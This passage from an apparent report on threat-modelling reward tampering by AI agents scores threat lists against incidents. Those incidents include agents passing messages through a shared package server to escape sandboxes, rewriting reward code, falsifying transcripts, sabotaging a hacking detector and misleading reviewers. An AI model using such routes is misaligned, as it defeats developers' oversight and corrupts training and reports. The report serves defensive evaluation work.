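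The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Web developers have had decades to catalogue common flaws, yet students with such a catalogue still missed about two thirds of the threats in it. Developers of training systems have a shorter catalogue, and the ten AI flaws that Microsoft's tool missed show how badly a tool can do on unfamiliar threats. Training can also change what an agent attempts, whereas a software update does not change a truck's driver. Recall for tampering could well be lower than 36 per cent. However, the low figures come from students, and none of these studies measured professionals' recall against a full reference list.

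Even a known recall for single threats would not tell a developer how many routes remain open. The attack tree for the invented training system has seven possible failures and nine minimal routes. Suppose that all seven failures are present, that a team finds each one independently with the same probability, and that it repairs everything it finds. A route that needs three failures is closed if the team finds any one of them. With recall of 36 per cent, the chance of this is

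1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%.

This is more encouraging than the recall figure alone, because a defender can close a route without seeing all of it. But an agent needs only one open route, and the team's chance of closing all nine is about 15 per cent. If recall rose to 80 per cent, which Scandariato and colleagues set as their standard for completeness, that chance would be about 85 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the team fixes every threat it finds, which is generous to the team. The Dutch interviews suggest that some threats are found but not fixed, and a team that sees only one step of a route may consider it too minor to fix. The calculation also assumes that the team's omissions are independent, but a team that forgets the package service is likely to miss all three failures that involve it.

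None of the studies described here measured recall for tampering by AI agents, so a developer cannot reliably estimate what share of these threats a threat model finds. Adamov and colleagues' method could provide a first estimate. The developer would build a copy of a training system with known weaknesses in its grader, transcripts and monitor, then give the design to analysts who had not been told about the weaknesses. The share of weaknesses they found would give recall, and counting the false threats they reported would also give precision. The results would still cover only the kinds of weakness that the developer had thought to plant.

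## Testing a finished threat model against reported cases

The developer checks the finished threat model against tampering that became known later. In most reported cases, agents found the weakness themselves, so these cases can test the threat model on weaknesses that its developer never thought to plant.

### Freezing and scoring a list

The team first saves a dated copy of its threat model that nobody can edit. It then collects cases that became known after that date. A case may have happened earlier, as long as nobody who worked on the threat model knew about it. For each case, a scorer answers three questions.

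1. Does the list include this kind of threat?
2. Does it include the part of the system that the agent altered or tried to alter?
3. Does it include the steps by which the agent could get there?

In the invented training system, "agents may falsify records" would earn credit for the kind of threat, and "agents may falsify new transcript entries" would also earn credit for the part of the system. To earn credit for the route, the threat model would have to describe three steps: an agent writes to the package service, the harness installs software from there unchecked, and the altered harness records false results. Routes are the most useful to a defender, who could block this attack at any of the three steps.

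In August 2019, Everitt and colleagues described three forms of reward tampering: tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its inputs. They wrote that together these cover the "main avenues" for gaining reward by tampering with the reward process. The list is convenient for this test because it was fixed before the earliest of the reported cases, which dates from 2024.

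The scores below are this report's own. A case gets credit for its kind if one of the three forms describes what the agent altered. It gets credit for the part only if a defender could identify the altered part from the 2019 wording, which mentions the program that determines the reward, the user who gives feedback and the agent's camera. "Arguable" means reasonable scorers could disagree. Anthropic's 2025 experiment has two rows because the model interfered with two separate assets.

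| Asset | Kind listed? | Part listed? | Route listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target software of a task | Arguable: an input, if the grader accepts a result from a substitute | No | No |
| New transcript entries | Arguable: an input only if a grader reads them | No | No |
| Existing transcript entries | Arguable, for the same reason | No | No |
| Grading process | Yes: reward function | Yes | No |
| Descriptions that human reviewers rely on | No: these reviewers gave no feedback to training | No | No |
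| Hidden reference program | No: the agent copied the answer and left the scoring alone | No | No |
| State of the task environment | Arguable: an input, but the agent did produce the required result | No | No |
| Grader's answer and timer | Yes: reward function | Yes | No |
| Test results | Yes: inputs | No | No |
| Tool for detecting reward hacking | No: it had no effect on a score | No | No |
| Code that calculates the reward | Yes: reward function | Yes | Yes |
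| Total out of 11 | 4, or 8 with the arguable cases | 3 | 1 |

The 2019 list covers up to eight of the 11 cases by kind, but only three by part and one by route. Everitt and colleagues were classifying incentives and had no particular training system to examine, so the low counts are not a fault in their work. A team that starts from their categories would still have to identify most of the routes itself. The list misses three cases altogether. Two of them, the misleading descriptions and the sabotaged detection tool, subvert oversight without affecting a reward, which the list was never meant to cover.

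The single success at the route level also counts for less because the case matches the list partly by design. The 2019 paper describes an agent hacking the program that determines its reward, and Denison and colleagues gave a model access to such a program to see whether it would do this.

Eleven rows are too few for percentages to mean much, especially as five come from the July 2026 incident. A scorer should also record whether any listed safeguard would have stopped the attack, even if nobody listed the attack's route, because repairing one step can close unlisted routes.

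### A package service as a channel between runs

OpenAI's message board is a good example of a route that a sensible list can miss. According to OpenAI's technical report, the network controls around its sandboxes were meant to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network.

This list covers the kind of threat involved in the agents' escape to the internet, since outbound traffic is its first item. It omits the possibility that agents could get out through the package server, which was one of the safeguards because it let them install software without contacting public sources directly.

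The list arguably fails at the first level for the message board, because none of its three risks is about one agent communicating with another. Uncontrolled traffic and prohibited destinations concern an agent's contact with the outside world, though better visibility might have revealed the board. This is a rough test, because OpenAI described these risks after the incident and the list covers only its network controls. The company may have considered communication between agents elsewhere, since it intended to keep the agents apart.

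METR reports that the package server was not built to hide users' activity from one another, so agents could notice each other's installations before exchanging any messages. On the main board in July, they could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install software. A team could therefore easily miss this route by finding that sandboxes could not upload packages and wrongly ruling out the threat.

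This also means that making the invented system's package service read-only might not stop agents from exchanging messages, though it would protect the software that the grader and harness install. To close that channel, the developer would have to remove the service or give each sandbox its own copy.

In early July, OpenAI restricted what agents could request from the package server, but within days the agents found another way to pass messages. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and OpenAI later removed the package server from its sandbox environment. Blocking a known route had left the same kind of threat open through the same component, so a team that adds a route to its list should look for others that lead to the same outcome.

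There had been earlier signs in training. OpenAI found that agents sometimes left notes in shared services, as a memory aid or to test the system, and that other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply, so a team that tracked only the overall rate would have seen no reason to revise its threat model.

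### Hindsight, broad categories and undetected cases

A scorer who knows how a case ended can easily read a prediction into a vague entry. Suppose a threat model from April 2026 contained the line "agents may misuse shared services". By August the line would look like a forecast of the message board, but in April it might only have led the team to limit downloads. One remedy is to show the entry to an engineer who doesn't know the case and ask what safeguard they would add in response. If that safeguard would not have affected the case, the entry should get no credit for predicting the route.

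Broad categories cause a similar problem. An agent that honestly repairs a program changes what the grader tests, so a loose definition of "tampering with inputs" would cover honest work. To check for this, the scorer can mix ordinary runs with the reported cases and count how many ordinary runs the list covers. A list with the single entry "something may go wrong" would score 11 out of 11 for kind, but it would also match every ordinary run.

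Everitt and colleagues say that an agent normally changes the world to match its objective, whereas an agent that tampers changes the objective to match the world. This distinction clearly separates an honest repair from a rewritten reward function, but it does not settle the case of the social media post, where the agent changed the world to match its objective without permission.

The most serious bias is that only detected cases can be scored. Suppose agents tamper in 20 ways and a developer's list contains ten of them. The developer has built monitors for the listed threats, so it detects nine of those ten but only three of the others. The list then covers 75 per cent of the detected ways (nine of 12), although it covers only half of all 20.

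Searches for past cases can have the same bias. OpenAI found both of the training cases listed for it in the table when it reviewed its runs after the July incident. It says hindsight had made it better at finding the types of behaviour seen in that incident, so its review was more likely to find similar cases than unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss a case even when its target is clear. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

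The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A scan that missed half of such incidents would find all four only one time in 16, so this one was probably fairly good at finding incidents of this kind. But an agent can alter a grader inside its own sandbox without contacting the internet, and a transcript with false results could hide the evidence. The scan is therefore weak evidence about how often Claude tampers with rewards or records.

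### Estimating what two teams both missed

A developer can get a rough idea of what is missing before any incident by having two teams list threats separately. Suppose one team finds 20 real threats, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The first team found ten of the second team's 15 threats, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all threats. If its 20 threats are two thirds of the total, the total is 30. In general,

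estimated total = (first team's threats × second team's threats) ÷ threats in common

= 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

One team found 20 threats and the other found 15, with 10 in common, so together they found 25 different threats. The overlap suggests a total of about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so there are probably about five threats that neither team found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

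The estimate depends heavily on how many threats the two teams share. If they share 12, the estimate is 25 and they have missed two. If they share eight, the estimate is 37.5 and they have missed ten or 11. Chance alone could easily cause that difference. The developer also has to remove false threats first and decide when two entries describe the same threat. Matching entries by part or by route is better than matching them by kind, because two teams will almost always agree that an agent might tamper with records, and counting that as a match would make both lists look nearly complete.

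The method assumes that the teams work independently and that no threat is much harder to find than another. A shared checklist breaks both assumptions. Suppose the system has 60 threats, but both teams rely only on STRIDE, which can lead them to only 30 of those threats. If one team lists 20 threats and the other lists 15, with ten in common, the estimated total is still 30. Having found 25 between them, the teams would think they had missed five threats when they had missed 35.

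The 30 threats that STRIDE does not lead to might include the persuasive comments and the reviewer who cannot halt a run. Even teams with different checklists can miss the same threats if they work from the same drawing or get help from the same language model. Dividing the system between the teams has the opposite effect. If one team concentrates on the grader and the other on the sandbox, they will find few threats in common and the estimate will be too high.

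A developer could reduce these problems by giving one team STRIDE and the other STPA, and having each team draw its own diagram of the system. Some threats would still be hard for anyone to find, so the developer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. It is most useful as a warning, because two teams that find few of the same threats have almost certainly missed many others.

### Attacking the system and revising the list

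Neither test can show that the safeguards on a list work, or that the list still fits the system. A threat model therefore needs regular attacks on the running system, repeated checks and clear triggers for revision. OpenAI's response to the July incident includes all three.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the first changes. The company required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. It designed new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it attacked and strengthened its research environment.

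OpenAI estimates that monitoring, just one of these changes, adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Many workloads also stayed paused until engineers could move them to the new environment.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This happened even though this kind of threat had been on OpenAI's list since before July and the company had just strengthened its controls against it. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, which removes many routes at once instead of blocking them one at a time.

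OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, groups what the models found into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Communication between isolated tasks is the kind of threat that began the July incident, and the models found it again after OpenAI had rebuilt the system with that incident in mind. This strongly supports testing the system itself, because a team reviewing the new design on paper might have marked this threat as closed.

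All three groups of findings concern containment. A developer worried about reward tampering should also give its attackers other goals, such as earning a score without doing the task, placing a false entry in a transcript or getting a run past the monitor unread. Any route that works should be added to the list, but a failed attack is weaker evidence, especially if the attackers and defenders come from the same model family.

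Systems also change between reviews. OpenAI warns in its technical report that security gaps often come from a combination of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It recommends having AI agents continually try to break a system's most important security properties, and says it is adding tripwires and automatic probes that regularly test its own controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, gives an example of what can happen without such checks: Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. A threat model that listed the classifier as a safeguard would have been wrong during that time.

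Some events should trigger a revision immediately. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra models might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of them with tools. It is also writing severity criteria for incident response, which will cover unauthorised coordination, attempts to get around a security boundary, and attacks on other companies' controls. The threat model's owners should also revise it after any event that meets those criteria, the addition of a new shared service, the disabling of a safeguard, or a relevant case at another company.

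A trigger for revising the threat model is more effective if other work has to wait for the revision. OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a current threat model were one of those documents, a team could not put off revising it indefinitely.

### How outsiders judge developers' accounts

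Most people outside a developer see its threat model only in a published summary, if at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, is one of the fullest such summaries. It makes its case on misalignment in eight main claims, then separately assesses specific pathways to harm. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and the seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Overall, Anthropic considers the risk low, up from its previous rating of "very low".

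In the report, Anthropic accepts that its models may have more hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. If it has missed this, it claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

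Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because its models had limited abilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

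A threat model can reach a correct conclusion even if its analysis is unsound. If the risk is low mainly because agents have limited ability, the argument for low risk weakens with each more capable AI model, even if the list of threats stays the same.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who carefully checked every claim in the public report could therefore still have come away too confident.

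The public does not always learn more when a reviewer gets more access. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned a different risk. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least use such a table to see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

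Outsiders can also find a missing route without private access. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI that starts out largely benign could develop dangerous motives while in use, and that these could become widespread. An analysis that stops at the end of training would miss this route, which the post considers the most plausible one to consistently hostile AI in the near future. The post says that the risk report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos deals with this route reasonably well and that other risk reports do not.

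Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra was one of the METR investigators of the July incident but writes in a personal capacity. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but many of them use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so no single event could disprove them. A dated list of routes is easier to check, because the route taken in each new case is either on the list or not.

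Publishing such a list could teach future models the routes. A developer could instead leave a dated copy with an outside reviewer, who would score it as cases became known and publish only the totals. Reviewers already keep track of versions. When METR (2026) reviewed a revised draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it published its reviews of both drafts and explained how they differed.

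### A reviewer's checklist

1. Is there a dated copy of the threat model that its authors cannot change?
2. Does each entry identify a part of the system and the steps by which an agent could reach it?
3. Does the drawing include every service that two runs share, and has anyone compared it with the connections that the sandboxes actually make?
4. Did two teams list threats separately, using different methods, and how many did they have in common?
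5. Which routes has someone tried on the running system, including routes to the grader, the transcripts and the monitor?
6. When did someone last confirm that each safeguard was switched on and working?
7. Which events require a revision, and what has to stop until somebody has made it?
8. How did the previous version score, by route, against cases that became known later?
9. Which of the developer's conclusions depend on evidence that the reviewer or the public has not seen?
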